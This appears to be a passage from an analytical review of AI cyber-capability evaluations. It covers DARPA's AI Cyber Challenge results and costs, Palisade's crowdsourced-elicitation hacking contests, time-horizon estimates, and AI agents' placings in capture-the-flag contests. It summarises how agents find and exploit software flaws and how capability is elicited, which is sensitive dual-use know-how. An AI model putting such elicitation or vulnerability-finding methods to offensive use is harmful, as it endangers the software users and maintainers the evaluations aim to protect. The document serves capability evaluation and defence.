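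The small-business awards also provide some evidence for open entry. Four of the seven finalists were on DARPA's list of funded businesses, but the winner and the third-place team were not. If DARPA had limited entry to the businesses it funded, it would have missed the best system.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave every finalist $50,000 in credits to use their models during development, and teams also got $100,000 of cloud computing. Teams could buy more model use with their own money. Three unscored practice rounds followed between April and June 2025. In the scored round, which began on 26 June and lasted about 143 hours, each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

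### What earned points

*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed account of the final. Organisers and members of three finalist teams, including the winner, helped write it. The scored tasks used 24 open-source projects containing 63 planted flaws. The organisers wrote most of these flaws by hand, modelling them on past ones, so that language models could not have memorised the answers. Some tasks required a system to search a whole project, and others only a recent change to the code.

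| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that triggers a flaw, for example by crashing the program | 1 to 2 |
| A repair that keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| A correct verdict on whether an automated warning is real | 0.5 to 1 |
| A bundle linking submissions about the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

An immediate submission got full points and a last-minute one got half. This did not apply to bundles, which teams could revise until the deadline. The points were meant to reflect how much of a developer's time each submission would save or waste.

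The organisers also reduced a team's points on each task if too many of its submissions were wrong. The reduction was negligible at 90% accuracy, 6% at 50% and 13% at 40%. These figures fit a multiplier of 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of correct submissions. A team would therefore lose few points if some of its submissions were wrong guesses, but many if nearly all of them were.

### The results

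In the semi-final, DARPA (2024) tested nearly 40 systems on modified versions of five widely used programs, including the Linux kernel. Together, the systems found 22 planted flaws and repaired 15. They also found one real flaw, in SQLite.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the finalists together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semi-final. (Press reports such as CyberScoop's give 77% and 61% for the final, because DARPA at first counted 70 planted flaws.) The improvement may have come from the extra year teams had, better models, or changes to the rules. In the semi-final, a system had to trigger a flaw itself before it could score for repairing it, which held back systems that were better at repair than at discovery.

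| Team | Final score | Points for finding flaws | Flaws found | Spent on language models | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 79.6 | 43 | $29,400 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 52.4 | 28 | $21,100 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 54.3 | 34 | $11,500 | $31,800 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 52.3 | 28 | $12,200 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 47.8 | 28 | $2,900 | $57,800 |
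| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 70.1 | 41 | $1,100 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.5 | 1 | $600 | $7,800 |

Team Atlanta brought together researchers from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities. Trail of Bits is a security company in New York, and Theori's members work in the United States and South Korea.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA initially counted 18, of which the systems repaired 11. Zhang and colleagues count 25, with 12 repaired. Woeste's *Hack to the Future* reports that engineers later reproduced 27 issues, but that some did not count as security problems under the projects' own policies and that an automated testing service had already found one.

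DARPA's most quoted figure is an average cost of $152 per task. The *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines a task as any successful submission of the four kinds and gives total spending as $359,000, which implies about 2,400 successes. But Zhang and colleagues' tables show only about 430 correct submissions, excluding duplicates, for an average of more than $800 each. DARPA may have counted duplicates, since Lacrosse's system alone sent more than 1,200 inputs that triggered the same flaw. Neither average includes the cost of developing the systems.

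### Why the scores understate ability

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between teams to whether their systems kept running. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early, but their scores stopped rising partway through. The likely trigger was Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, which took up about a terabyte of disk space once prepared for testing. Lacrosse's main machine ran out of memory and never recovered. Even Team Atlanta's system silently failed on every task from one Java project.

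The ban on human help makes sense for a contest in automation, but a criminal whose system crashed would restart it. A low score could mean that a system lacked the ability, that it broke down or that its makers chose a poor strategy, and Zhang and colleagues could not tell from the records which was the case.

The emphasis on repair also obscures how well the teams found flaws. Team Atlanta, the winner, earned only a fifth of its points for finding them. 42-b3yond-6ug found 41 flaws, only two fewer than Team Atlanta, but came sixth because it lost most of its points for repairs to a bug in its software. An evaluator worried about attacks would have ranked it second, since an attacker doesn't need to repair anything.

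Finding many flaws does not necessarily show that a system's language model is good at finding them. The team 42-b3yond-6ug spent only $1,100 on language models and relied mainly on fuzzing, a long-established technique in which a computer feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until something breaks.

Zhang and colleagues ran fuzzing alone on the same tasks in the laboratory, and it found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The finalists found 22 that it missed, often where an input had to follow a complicated format or satisfy a logical condition that random changes seldom meet. Zhang and colleagues credit these finds largely to the language models. This is plausible because several teams had added little else to basic fuzzing, but nobody reran the finalists' systems without the models.

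They also conclude that a system that reliably applied basic methods would have finished in the top three. The contest therefore mainly tested whether an AI system could cope with many different projects, rather than how difficult a flaw it could find. The 22 flaws that fuzzing missed are more informative for an evaluator than the final scores.

### What the field added to the best team

Together the finalists found 54 planted flaws. Team Atlanta, the winner, found at most 43 of them, so the other teams found at least 11 that it missed. By contrast, Sculley and colleagues reported that combining submissions in Kaggle's contests added little or nothing to the top entry. Breakdowns may explain some of the difference, since the Java project on which Team Atlanta's system failed contained seven planted flaws. Even so, an organiser who looked only at the winner would have underestimated what AI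 systems could find that summer.

The spending limits mattered less than in the ARC Prize. No team spent its full allowance on computing or language models. Teams that spent more on models generally scored higher, but this is weak evidence that spending helped, because a system that crashes stops both spending and scoring.

Rationing time did lead to some lost points. Team Atlanta's system faced dozens of tasks at once, so it allowed 30 minutes for each repair. For one flaw in Wireshark, rebuilding the program took most of that time, and the system failed to repair the flaw. One of the system's components later repaired it in the laboratory. The winning team therefore under-elicited its system because of the contest's format, not because it lacked skill or money.

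The AI Cyber Challenge has other limits as a measure of dangerous capability. Crashing a program is usually an early step in an attack, well short of taking control of a computer, and the contest did not require the later steps. The published results also include no human baseline.

The results also became outdated quickly. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) tested ordinary commercial coding agents on the 63 planted flaws, using the latest versions from February 2026 and no special instructions. The best repaired about 45, compared with 33 for a 2025 agent in the same test and 43 for all seven finalists combined in the contest. The comparison with the finalists favours the newer agents, which were given an input that triggered each flaw and did not have to find it. Still, after six months of progress, general-purpose products could do much of what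 specialists had spent two years building systems to do.

About a fifth of the best agents' repairs passed every automatic check but were wrong. Some stopped the crash without removing its cause, and others changed the program's normal behavior. The researchers found these errors by reading all 630 repairs. A contest that relied only on automatic checks would have overstated what the agents could do.

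### The open release and its use since

The finalists had to agree to release their systems as open source to accept their prizes. DARPA wanted developers and defenders to get the technology sooner, and its director argued that they needed an edge because attackers were already using AI. Four teams published their systems on 8 August 2025, the day DARPA announced the winner, and the rest did so later. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people could adapt the designs for attack, but argue that tools that also repair flaws favour defenders.

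For months, few people outside the original teams could use the systems. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined all seven in *OSS-CRS* and called them "largely unusable" by anyone else. The teams had built them for the contest's cloud computing set-up, which closed after the final. Team Atlanta's system needed more than 20 cloud machines. Researchers also could not easily combine the best flaw-finder from one system with the best repairer from another.

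Chin and colleagues, most of whom work at Georgia Tech, built a common framework to solve these problems. They moved Team Atlanta's system into it and found ten previously unknown flaws, three of them serious, in eight projects. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, adopted the framework in April 2026 (Diecks, 2026, *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*). By August, it included components from every finalist's system, according to USENIX (2026).

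The teams have kept finding flaws in real software. Woeste reports that the Fuzzing Brain team found 62 flaws in 26 projects, and that maintainers had confirmed 43 of the flaws and repaired 36. Team Atlanta found 25 in 16 projects, and 42-b3yond-6ug found 12 in the Linux kernel and related components and 10 in other programs. These results show that the systems can find real flaws as well as planted ones, which is good evidence against overfitting. But in each case the people using the system had built it or belonged to the team that did. There is much less evidence of what outsiders have achieved with the released code, for defence or attack.

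## The 2025 hacking contests run to test crowdsourced elicitation

Unlike DARPA, Palisade Research set out to test open entry itself. In March 2025 it opened two hacking contests to AI teams to see whether outsiders could get more out of AI systems than in-house evaluators do. Petrov and Volkov, who ran the experiment, call this approach crowdsourced elicitation. Palisade worked with Hack The Box, a company that hosts practice challenges and contests for hackers.

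The two 2025 hacking contests are the most direct test of crowdsourced elicitation so far, but they were small. AI teams entered seven agents in the first contest and four in the second.

### The two contests

AI vs. Humans ran for 48 hours from 14 March, with 20 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. CTFtime, a website that lists hacking contests, gave the difficulty as very easy to medium. AI and human teams worked on the same challenges and shared one scoreboard, ranked by points and then by speed. Entrants could solve everything on their own computers, which opened the contest to agents with technical limitations, according to The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*.

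Cyber Apocalypse, held the same month, was a much larger Hack The Box event to which the organisers added an AI track. It attracted 18,369 people in 8,129 teams. It had 62 challenges in 11 categories, with 77 flags in total because some challenges hid more than one. Many challenges required an agent to interact with a remote machine.

Petrov and Volkov say the bounties for the two contests totaled $7,500. CTFtime lists a $7,500 prize pool for AI vs. Humans alone, which included prizes that human teams could also win. Either way, the sums were modest, and the best AI team in the first contest received $750.

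### What the agents solved

In AI vs. Humans, four of the seven agents solved 19 of the 20 challenges, one solved 18, and two solved 14. Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) counts eight AI teams, five of them with 19, while The Decoder counts six teams and seven agents, presumably because Palisade entered two agents. The published accounts do not explain the extra team in Hack The Box's count, but the highest score is 19 with or without it.

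Every agent failed the same challenge, and the four best agents each solved the other 19. Combining all the agents' solutions would therefore have covered no more challenges than any one of those four did. In DARPA's final, by contrast, the other teams found at least 11 flaws that the winner missed.

The challenge that the agents failed to solve was also the hardest for people, with only about 14% of active human teams solving it. Hack The Box guessed that it might require inspecting a program while it runs, and argued that AI systems only read code as text. This is a doubtful explanation for the winner's failure, since its scaffold let the model run security tools. Hack The Box also guessed that the program's code was heavily disguised, but said it had confirmed neither explanation.

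On the other 19, the agents were about as fast as the best human teams. The median progress of the top three agents closely followed that of the top ten human teams. Some members of those teams told Palisade that they had competed for years, one of them on internationally ranked teams. *Skill or Shortcut*, a later white paper from CyLab Academy, fairly judged the AI teams competitive with strong human play but not yet ahead of the best. Hack The Box's headline, that AI agents can rival top hackers, overstates the result because the challenges went no higher than medium difficulty.

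Cyber Apocalypse was much harder for the agents. The best one solved 20 of the 62 challenges, and the others solved 5, 3 and 2. CAI, a system built by the Spanish company Alias Robotics, won the AI ranking in both contests. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) describe the system in *CAI*. They ran it under light supervision but mostly without human help, and switched it off after three hours.

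The company reports that CAI improved between the contests, from 19 flags to 30 in the first three hours of each. But the first contest had only 20 flags, so 19 was nearly the maximum. CAI solved 19 challenges in the first contest and 20 in the second, where the challenges were harder. CAI may well have improved, but this comparison can't show by how much.

### Top 5% of whom?

CAI finished 20th in AI vs. Humans and 859th in Cyber Apocalypse. Petrov and Volkov describe these ranks as the top 5% and top 10%. Both percentages are out of all registered teams, including those that solved nothing.

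| Contest | CAI's place | Registered teams | Teams that solved something | Place among registered teams | Place among teams that solved something |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs. Humans | 20th | 403 | 158 | top 5.0% | top 12.7% |
| Cyber Apocalypse | 859th | 8,129 | 3,994 | top 10.6% | top 21.5% |

In the first contest, 245 of the 403 teams solved no challenges, although some were very easy. Most of these teams probably registered and never played. In the second contest, just over half of all teams solved none. Teams that did not play provide no evidence about human ability, so the last column is the better guide. Even that column somewhat overstates CAI's performance, because a team that solved one challenge on the first evening and then lost interest still counts as a team that CAI beat.

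A single challenge also had a large effect on CAI's rank in AI vs. Humans. Hack The Box reports that 19 human teams solved all 20 challenges, so an agent that missed one could finish no higher than 20th. CAI solved 19 and took 20th place because it was the fastest of the teams with that score. It had been sixth during the first three hours. If the organisers had left out the challenge CAI missed, speed would have decided the order at the top, and CAI might have ranked much higher.

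Speed, in turn, depended partly on when each team started its agent. Anthropic's agent, which a researcher started 32 minutes late, came 30th with as many solved challenges as CAI. An evaluator measuring what AI systems can do should treat the two results as equal.

Percentiles like these are easy to explain to policymakers, which Palisade considers one of the attractions of contests. But a "top 5%" result depends on who enters as much as on the AI system. If the organisers had advertised more widely to beginners, the same agents would have ranked in a higher percentile.

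### A time horizon of about one hour

Petrov and Volkov also used the human teams' records to express the result in a way that does not depend on rank. A 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people need for it, at which an AI system succeeds half the time. METR developed the method for software tasks. The underlying formula comes from the theory of examinations, as Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, explains:

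P(success) = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(θ − β)))

Here θ is the system's ability, β is the task's difficulty, and *a* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get harder. METR used the logarithm of the human solving time as β. The calculation for Cyber Apocalypse is as follows.

1. For each challenge, take the median time that strong human teams needed to solve it.
2. Record whether an AI agent solved the challenge.
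3. Find the values of *a* and θ for which the curve best fits these successes and failures.
4. Read off the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. This happens where β equals θ.

With the top 1% of human teams as the standard, the curve crossed 50% at 1.3 hours (78 minutes). Petrov and Volkov summarise this as an ability to "reliably" solve challenges that take a median participant an hour or less. However, the 78-minute figure is based on the top 1% of teams, not the median participant, and a system that succeeds half the time is not reliable in the ordinary sense. If, for illustration, *a* were 1 with time counted in doublings, the system would solve 73% of the challenges that take people 39 minutes and 27% of those that take 156 minutes. It would reach 80% only on challenges of about half an hour.

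A challenge that took the best teams 78 minutes would usually take a typical participant longer, and many would never finish it. Solving times exist only for teams that succeeded, so the records of ordinary teams leave out the people for whom the challenge was too hard. The top teams are a better standard for this reason, and because they were trying to finish quickly.

Elsewhere, solve times can be very misleading. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compared CAI with the first people to solve each of 18 older challenges on Hack The Box's platform and found it 346 times as fast overall. Nearly half of the total human time came from one challenge, rated very easy, which nobody solved for almost five days and CAI solved in 19 seconds. People surely weren't working on it that whole time, so the ratio mostly reflects their lack of urgency.

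The contest figure is also biased downward. CAI's makers stopped it after three hours, and any challenges it had not yet solved counted as failures, even if it could have solved them with more time. The other three agents contributed few successes, so the horizon largely reflects CAI's performance in those three hours.

Other researchers have since measured horizons for hacking tasks, with very different results.

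| Measurement | Best systems | Human times | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Apocalypse, March 2025 | Mainly CAI, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Median of the top 1% of teams | 78 minutes |
| Peters, mid-2025 | o4-mini and other models in a plain scaffold | Mostly estimates made with AI help, some fastest-team times | 6 minutes |
| Lyptus Research, early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex | Human experts | About 3 hours |

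Peters found a horizon a thirteenth as long as the contest's, even though the models tested were released after the one CAI used. Peters worked alone, on a private budget, and gave each model one attempt per task, with at most 15 or 25 actions on the hacking challenges. The choice of human times also mattered. For the hardest set, Peters mostly used the time of the fastest team in the original contest, and based the other estimates for hacking challenges on those. If a task takes the fastest team ten minutes and a typical expert an hour, counting it as a ten-minute task shortens the horizon. Peters agreed with a reader that using the fastest times could explain much of the low result, and later named the single attempts and AI-assisted time estimates as limitations in *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025).

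The Lyptus result provides a rough check on both earlier figures. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the horizon has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. The models at the end of that trend appeared about a year, or 2.1 doublings, after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Dividing their three-hour horizon by 2^2.1 gives about 42 minutes for early 2025, and the contest result is nearly twice that. The same calculation gives about 55 minutes for the best model Peters tested, nine times the figure Peters found.

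The contest came much closer to the later trend than a careful individual did with newer models. I can't credit all of this to open entry, because the three measurements used different tasks and people. The AI Security Institute also considers time horizons inexact, because AI systems fail at some tasks that people do quickly, but easily complete others that people find hard.

### Who entered and how hard they tried

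The case for open entry depends on capable outsiders taking part. Palisade invited nine start-ups, and none accepted. Their reasons are not on record, but a company that sells an AI hacking tool would gain little from a $750 prize and could lose customers if it finished behind a hobbyist. It might also not want to show competitors what its system can do. The companies with the most relevant experience may therefore be the hardest to recruit with a small prize.

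The entrants varied widely in effort. The CAI team spent about 500 hours on its system, while Imperturbable spent 17, mostly on improving the prompts for existing agents. Palisade entered an off-the-shelf agent and the older one it had built for InterCode-CTF. Anthropic's researcher was moving house at the time and left the company's agent running.

CAI's developers earned $1.50 in prize money for each hour of work. At $50 an hour, their time alone would have cost $25,000, over three times the whole prize pool. Palisade got the work almost free because they were already developing the system as an open-source product, and the result gave them something to advertise. An organiser whose tasks interest no company could not count on getting work on such terms.

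In AI vs. Humans, the additional effort only made CAI faster. It captured its last flag half an hour before the next AI team, but both it and an off-the-shelf agent solved 19 challenges. This ought to worry an evaluator more than the 500-hour result does, because someone with no interest in building scaffolds could have reached the same score.

### Did outsiders find more?

Palisade had chosen the difficulty of AI vs. Humans by trying its older agent on similar challenges, aiming for a set where the agent would solve about half. Against that expectation, solving 19 out of 20 looks like a large success for the outsiders. Petrov and Volkov write that the AI teams' strong performance suggests that open-market elicitation can usefully complement in-house work.

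But the older agent also took part, and it solved 14. The organisers had misjudged the difficulty by about four challenges, which is not surprising with only 20. An agent with a 50% chance of solving each challenge would solve 14 or more about 6% of the time. So the gap to explain is five challenges, from 14 to 19, instead of nine, from 10 to 19.

Palisade's other entry came second among the AI teams, so it too must have solved 19 challenges. The organisers' own staff, using a ready-made agent, therefore matched the best outside entry on everything except time. Measured by the number of challenges solved, open entry did not raise the lower bound on what AI could do.

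The older agent's lower score may have been due as much to its model as to its scaffold. Palisade had designed it around the models of 2024, whereas CAI used one that was a few weeks old. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran several models in CAI on the same 23 practice challenges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19, o3-mini 14 and GPT-4o 11. Changing the model alone made a difference at least as large as the one between Palisade's two agents. An in-house team that updated its model before each test might not have needed outside ideas.

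The contest was close to saturation, so it could reveal little about what outsiders had to offer. Several teams solved 19 challenges and no agent solved the remaining one, so even a team with a much better system than Palisade's could have gained at most one flag.

Cyber Apocalypse had enough hard challenges to separate the AI entrants. Alias Robotics solved 20 of the 62, four times as many as the next-best AI entrant. Without its entry, the contest would have suggested that AI agents could solve only 5, when they could solve at least 20. This is better evidence for open entry than anything in AI vs. Humans, although Petrov and Volkov's headline result comes from that earlier contest. It also shows the risk of relying on a small field, since the finding depended on one company's decision to enter.

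The other agents scored low because their builders had mostly designed them to work on a local machine, while many of the challenges required a connection to a remote one. An in-house team would have noticed the problem in the first hour and could have spent a week fixing it, but contestants had to deal with it during the contest. The gap of 20 to 5 therefore partly reflects which scaffold happened to suit the format, and it does not show that a professional evaluator would have scored 5.

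The experiment lacked a proper control, which would have been a capable in-house team doing its best on the same challenges with the same models and a comparable budget. Palisade's two entries are the nearest substitute, but neither seems to have been a serious attempt to elicit the maximum capability. Without that control, the contests can show that AI systems did better than the organisers had expected, but not that a crowd elicits more than an evaluator would. A later live contest, by Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), did run 12 agent set-ups on the same fresh tasks that human teams attempted.

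Both contests had the advantage of using new challenges. Peters, who used published challenges, found models searching the web for solutions and had to restrict their internet access.

### The proposal for elicitation bounties

Petrov and Volkov present elicitation bounties as a cheap way to keep up with new capabilities and as a complement to in-house evaluation.

Hacking contests suit crowdsourced elicitation unusually well because flags make judging easy and the human competitors provide a baseline. The organiser also doesn't need to guess in advance which scaffold will work. Many other dangerous capabilities have no equivalent of a flag, and Palisade's contests provide no evidence that crowdsourced elicitation would work for them.

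The cost of crowdsourced elicitation depends on how much effort the organiser wants to attract. The $7,500 attracted one serious outside effort and a handful of lighter ones. To get several teams to work for 500 hours each, an organiser would probably have to pay much more or find tasks that companies are already trying to solve. The nine refusals suggest that an invitation and a small prize are not enough.

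Suitable challenges are getting harder to supply. RAND researchers Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues conclude in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that capture-the-flag challenges may be approaching saturation as a test. They think relevant tests will need defenders who detect and respond to the attack, which costs considerably more to set up and makes the result depend on the defenders' skill. A bounty on such a task would lose much of the simplicity that made Palisade's contests inexpensive.

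Organisers have nevertheless taken up parts of the idea. Hack The Box followed AI vs. Humans with Neurogrid in November 2025. *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025), an entrant's account, describes it as the company's first contest for AI agents only. Neurogrid offered the top three teams $50,000 in AI credits, more than six times Palisade's pool. At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2026, AI Village invited people to submit autonomous agents to *HalCTF* and promised that they would not need expensive hardware. Gray Swan's *Machine-in-the-Middle*, co-sponsored by Hack The Box, offered prizes to people who use AI on security tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute helps sponsor Gray Swan's wider contest platform, so at least one government evaluator sees some value in paying for outside effort.

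Palisade next entered GPT-5 in elite hacking contests itself instead of crowdsourcing the elicitation, and reported the results in November 2025 in *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025). GPT-5 came 25th in one of the year's hardest contests, ahead of 93% of the human participants and between the teams ranked third and seventh in the world. The contest supplied hard, fresh challenges and strong human opponents, and an in-house team did the elicitation, so Palisade did not have to recruit anyone or offer a bounty. This arrangement keeps most of what worked in March 2025.

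## Hacking contests entered by AI agents since 2025

Anthropic began entering AI models in hacking contests in February 2025 instead of recruiting outsiders, and Palisade later did the same with GPT-5. However, the human opponents are a useful comparison only if they work without AI, and by 2026 many of them used it.

### Claude's seven contests

Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) gives all seven results, including the failures. Two came from the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams keep a network running while the organisers attack it. The other five came from capture-the-flag events.

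| Contest in 2025 | Opponents | Challenges solved | Claude's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber defence, regional qualifier (February) | College teams | Not applicable | 10th of 28 |
| PicoCTF (March) | Mostly high-school students | 32 of 41 | 297th of 10,460 |
| AI vs. Humans (March) | Anyone, including other AI teams | 19 of 20 | 30th of 161 |
| Cyber defence, regional final (March) | College teams that had qualified | Not applicable | 6th of 9 |
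| PlaidCTF (April) | Experts | None | Unplaced |
| DEF CON qualifier (April) | Experts | None | Unplaced |
| Airbnb (June) | Invited teams from technology companies | 15 of 30 | 39th of about 180 |

Anthropic writes that Claude often placed in the top 25%, which it did in three of the seven contests. Its best result was in PicoCTF, where it ranked in the top 3% of registered teams, or the top 4.5% of the 6,533 teams that solved at least one challenge.

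The two scores of zero give limited information about Claude's ability. About 70% of the teams in PlaidCTF also solved nothing, so the contest could not separate Claude from most of them. A test that is too hard hides differences among weak entrants, just as a saturated test hides them among strong ones. Teams also get no credit for partial progress toward a flag, so the scores don't show whether Claude came close.

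The defensive results probably overstate Claude's ability. In the qualifier, the attackers targeted it less aggressively than they did the human teams. In the regional final, it did not have to defend physical equipment such as security cameras, because Anthropic could not reproduce that part of the human teams' set-up.

Anthropic's own staff did the elicitation, so these results are not a test of open entry. The company liked the contests partly because nobody has time to improve a model once a contest has begun, so the results give an accurate picture of its abilities at that point. The lack of time is a drawback for an evaluator who wants to find the upper limit, because someone who can stop and repair a faulty set-up will usually elicit more capability.

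### What the contests exposed

Claude's setup had several faults. In PicoCTF, Claude made its slowest progress while a researcher copied the challenges into an ordinary chat window and discussed them with it. It did far better with direct access to Kali Linux, an operating system with standard security tools. This was not a controlled comparison, because different challenges remained at each stage, but the improvement fits the earlier results on InterCode-CTF. In the first defensive contest, the researchers accidentally gave Claude an outdated version of the software it used to type commands. They had better software for the second, but the field was also stronger, so the difference between Claude's two ranks does not measure how much the software helped.

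Long contests also revealed failures that short puzzles end too soon to reveal. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When Claude had nearly filled its context window, it summarized its progress and continued from the summary. This generally worked, but one server displayed an animated aquarium, drawn in text characters, at login. The animation filled the context window, the summary left out what Claude had been trying to do, and Claude never managed to log in. During a qualifying round, Claude eventually stopped defending its network and instead wrote pseudo-philosophical notes on the nature of security, for reasons Anthropic does not fully understand.

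The aquarium failure is spurious in METR's terms, because it has nothing to do with skill at hacking and an evaluator could probably fix it by cutting off long output. The lapse into philosophy is harder to classify. If it recurred whenever the model worked for many hours, it would be a real limit on the attacks the model could carry out alone.

Claude was also very fast. In AI vs. Humans, with several copies working on different challenges at the same time, it kept pace with the leading human team for about 17 minutes, after Anthropic corrected for Claude's late start. In the Airbnb contest, Claude solved 13 challenges in the first hour and stood fourth. It solved only two more in the next two days and finished 39th, because people kept solving challenges that it could not. An evaluator who looked only at the first hour would have thought Claude was as good as the best teams.

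### Results over the following year

Agents did better over the next year, but some had more human help than others, and several of the accounts come from the agents' own makers.

| Contest | Result | Human help | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragos, October 2025 | 32 of 34 challenges, 6th of more than 1,000 teams | People fetched challenges, submitted flags and gave small hints | The agent's makers |
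| Florida State University, November 2025 | 1st of 22 teams that solved anything | The makers call the agent autonomous | The agent's makers |
| Neurogrid, November 2025 | 32 of 36 challenges, when a human team solved all 36 | The organiser calls the AI entrants "augmented" teams | The organiser |
| University contest, study from February 2026 | 4,900 of 7,700 points, behind one human team | None; the agents worked alone | Researchers who hosted the contest |
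| Codegate, July 2026 | 18th, against 20 teams of finalists | The organiser presents the agent as a competitor in its own right | The organiser, which helped to build the agent |
| Hack The Box benchmark, 2026 | Agents in 17 of the top 25 teams | People and agents worked together | The organiser |

The Dragos contest concerns industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power stations. The AI entrant was CAI, the Alias Robotics agent that had won the AI ranking in both of Palisade's contests. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reports that CAI was in first place overall between the seventh and eighth hours. It also reports that CAI reached 10,000 points 37% faster than the top five human teams did on average. The fastest of those teams took 5.59 hours and CAI took 5.42, a lead of ten minutes, or 3%.

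The company switched CAI off halfway through the 48 hours and accepted penalties for using the organisers' hints. It says both choices lowered CAI's final score, but they probably made little difference to its rank. CAI had stopped scoring by about the twentieth hour and had failed at both remaining challenges. Only the top three teams solved one of these, and no team solved the other. Before the penalties, CAI had the same number of points as the teams in fourth and fifth place.

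CAI's next contest, Pointer Overflow, lasted 64 days. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agent joined on day 51, solved 44 challenges in 8.5 hours, and finished 21st of 635 teams after 60 hours. The paper estimates that CAI would have reached the maximum score in about 80 hours. That would match a steady pace, but CAI solved only 14 more challenges after the first 8.5 hours, as one would expect of an agent that solves the easy ones first.

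CAI then won Neurogrid, ahead of 154 other AI teams, with 41 of the 45 flags. Hack The Box had also given the challenges to human teams working without AI. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the human rate across the whole field and 1.69 times the human rate among the top 5%. The top human team solved four more challenges than the top AI team, although the best AI teams were still three to four times as fast. Weak human teams probably explain much of the AI teams' large average advantage, and they do not matter to an evaluator looking for the upper limit.

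CAI left challenges unsolved in all five contests that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe, so their results don't support their conclusion that contests made up of separate puzzles are now "a solved game" for a well-built agent. The researchers recommend contests in which teams attack one another's machines while defending their own. Such contests would test how an agent copes with an opponent who adapts, but the agent's score would depend on who else had entered, as in Axelrod's tournaments.

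### Agents against students

*STRIATUM-CTF* (Hugglestone, Chacko and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that won a four-hour contest at Florida State University. The agent connected Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general-purpose model, to publicly available security tools. It scored 215 points, and the best student teams scored 205 and 200. It solved its last challenge with seven minutes left, so a slightly shorter contest might have had a different winner. Hugglestone and colleagues call the result a demonstration of feasibility rather than superiority, and point out that the same agent in the same set-up sometimes solved a challenge on one run and failed it on another.

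They also tested how much written guidance the agent needed. Across 180 runs on 15 challenges, it succeeded 86.7% of the time with the full instructions from the contest and 77.8% of the time with instructions one-sixtieth as long. This difference could easily be due to chance. Every run solved nine of the challenges, so only the other six could reveal an effect. On those six, the success rates were 67% and 44%, but there were too few runs to rule out chance. All the runs used the same tools, so the experiment did not measure how much the tools contributed.

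Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) made a more informative comparison in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*. They hosted a 24-hour university contest with 17 new challenges and, in parallel, ran 12 autonomous agents on the same challenges, combining four scaffolds with three Claude models. The best agent would have come second and cost $96.32 to run.

That score is the best of 12, so someone who had to choose a single set-up beforehand could have expected a lower one. The model limited how well an agent could do, and the scaffold determined how close the agent came to that limit. All four scaffolds did about equally badly with the weaker models, but the choice of scaffold mattered a great deal with stronger ones, where those that could plan over long periods and use interactive tools did best.

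The study's most useful findings are about how people work with AI. Of the 95 contestants, 41 took part in the research and had an AI assistant. Tang and colleagues read the 2,299 messages in these participants' conversations with the assistant. Many had meant to work alongside it, but handed it entire challenges once they were under pressure. Novices often left out information the assistant needed, or repeated a request in the hope of a better answer. The agents working alone avoided these mistakes and outscored most of the human teams.

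Adding people can therefore elicit less from a model than letting it work alone. This counts against open entry, but these outsiders were mostly beginners. Seventeen of the 41 had never entered such a contest, and those with more expertise wrote better prompts and got better results. People could also manage some challenges that the agents failed, so an expert working with a good agent might well have done better than either alone, though the study did not test that combination.

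The student teams in this contest are also an imperfect baseline for human skill, because many of their members had AI help. The best agent came second, but nobody knows where it would have placed against the same students working without AI.

### Codegate and DEF CON

The standard was far higher at Codegate, held in Seoul. Its 20 finalist teams came through a qualifying round with 3,333 participants, according to the Korean-language report *'코드게이트 2026' 성료...일본팀 일반부 우승* (김, 2026). The AI entrant, built by the university KAIST and the Codegate Security Forum, took part as an unranked guest and did not have to qualify. It placed 18th in the general division, which is much more impressive than 18th place in an open student contest would be. It also came second in the division for people under 19.

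The agent started well here too, ranking seventh at one point on the first day (김, 2026, *KAIST AI해커 7위...수시로 순위 변경*). After the contest, 유 (2026), in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*, described its 18th-place finish as a sign that AI had not yet surpassed human strategy and judgment on complex problems. But the same article attributes victory in the contest largely to skill in combining several AI models. If so, the contest compared an agent working alone with experts who had agents of their own, not with unaided people.

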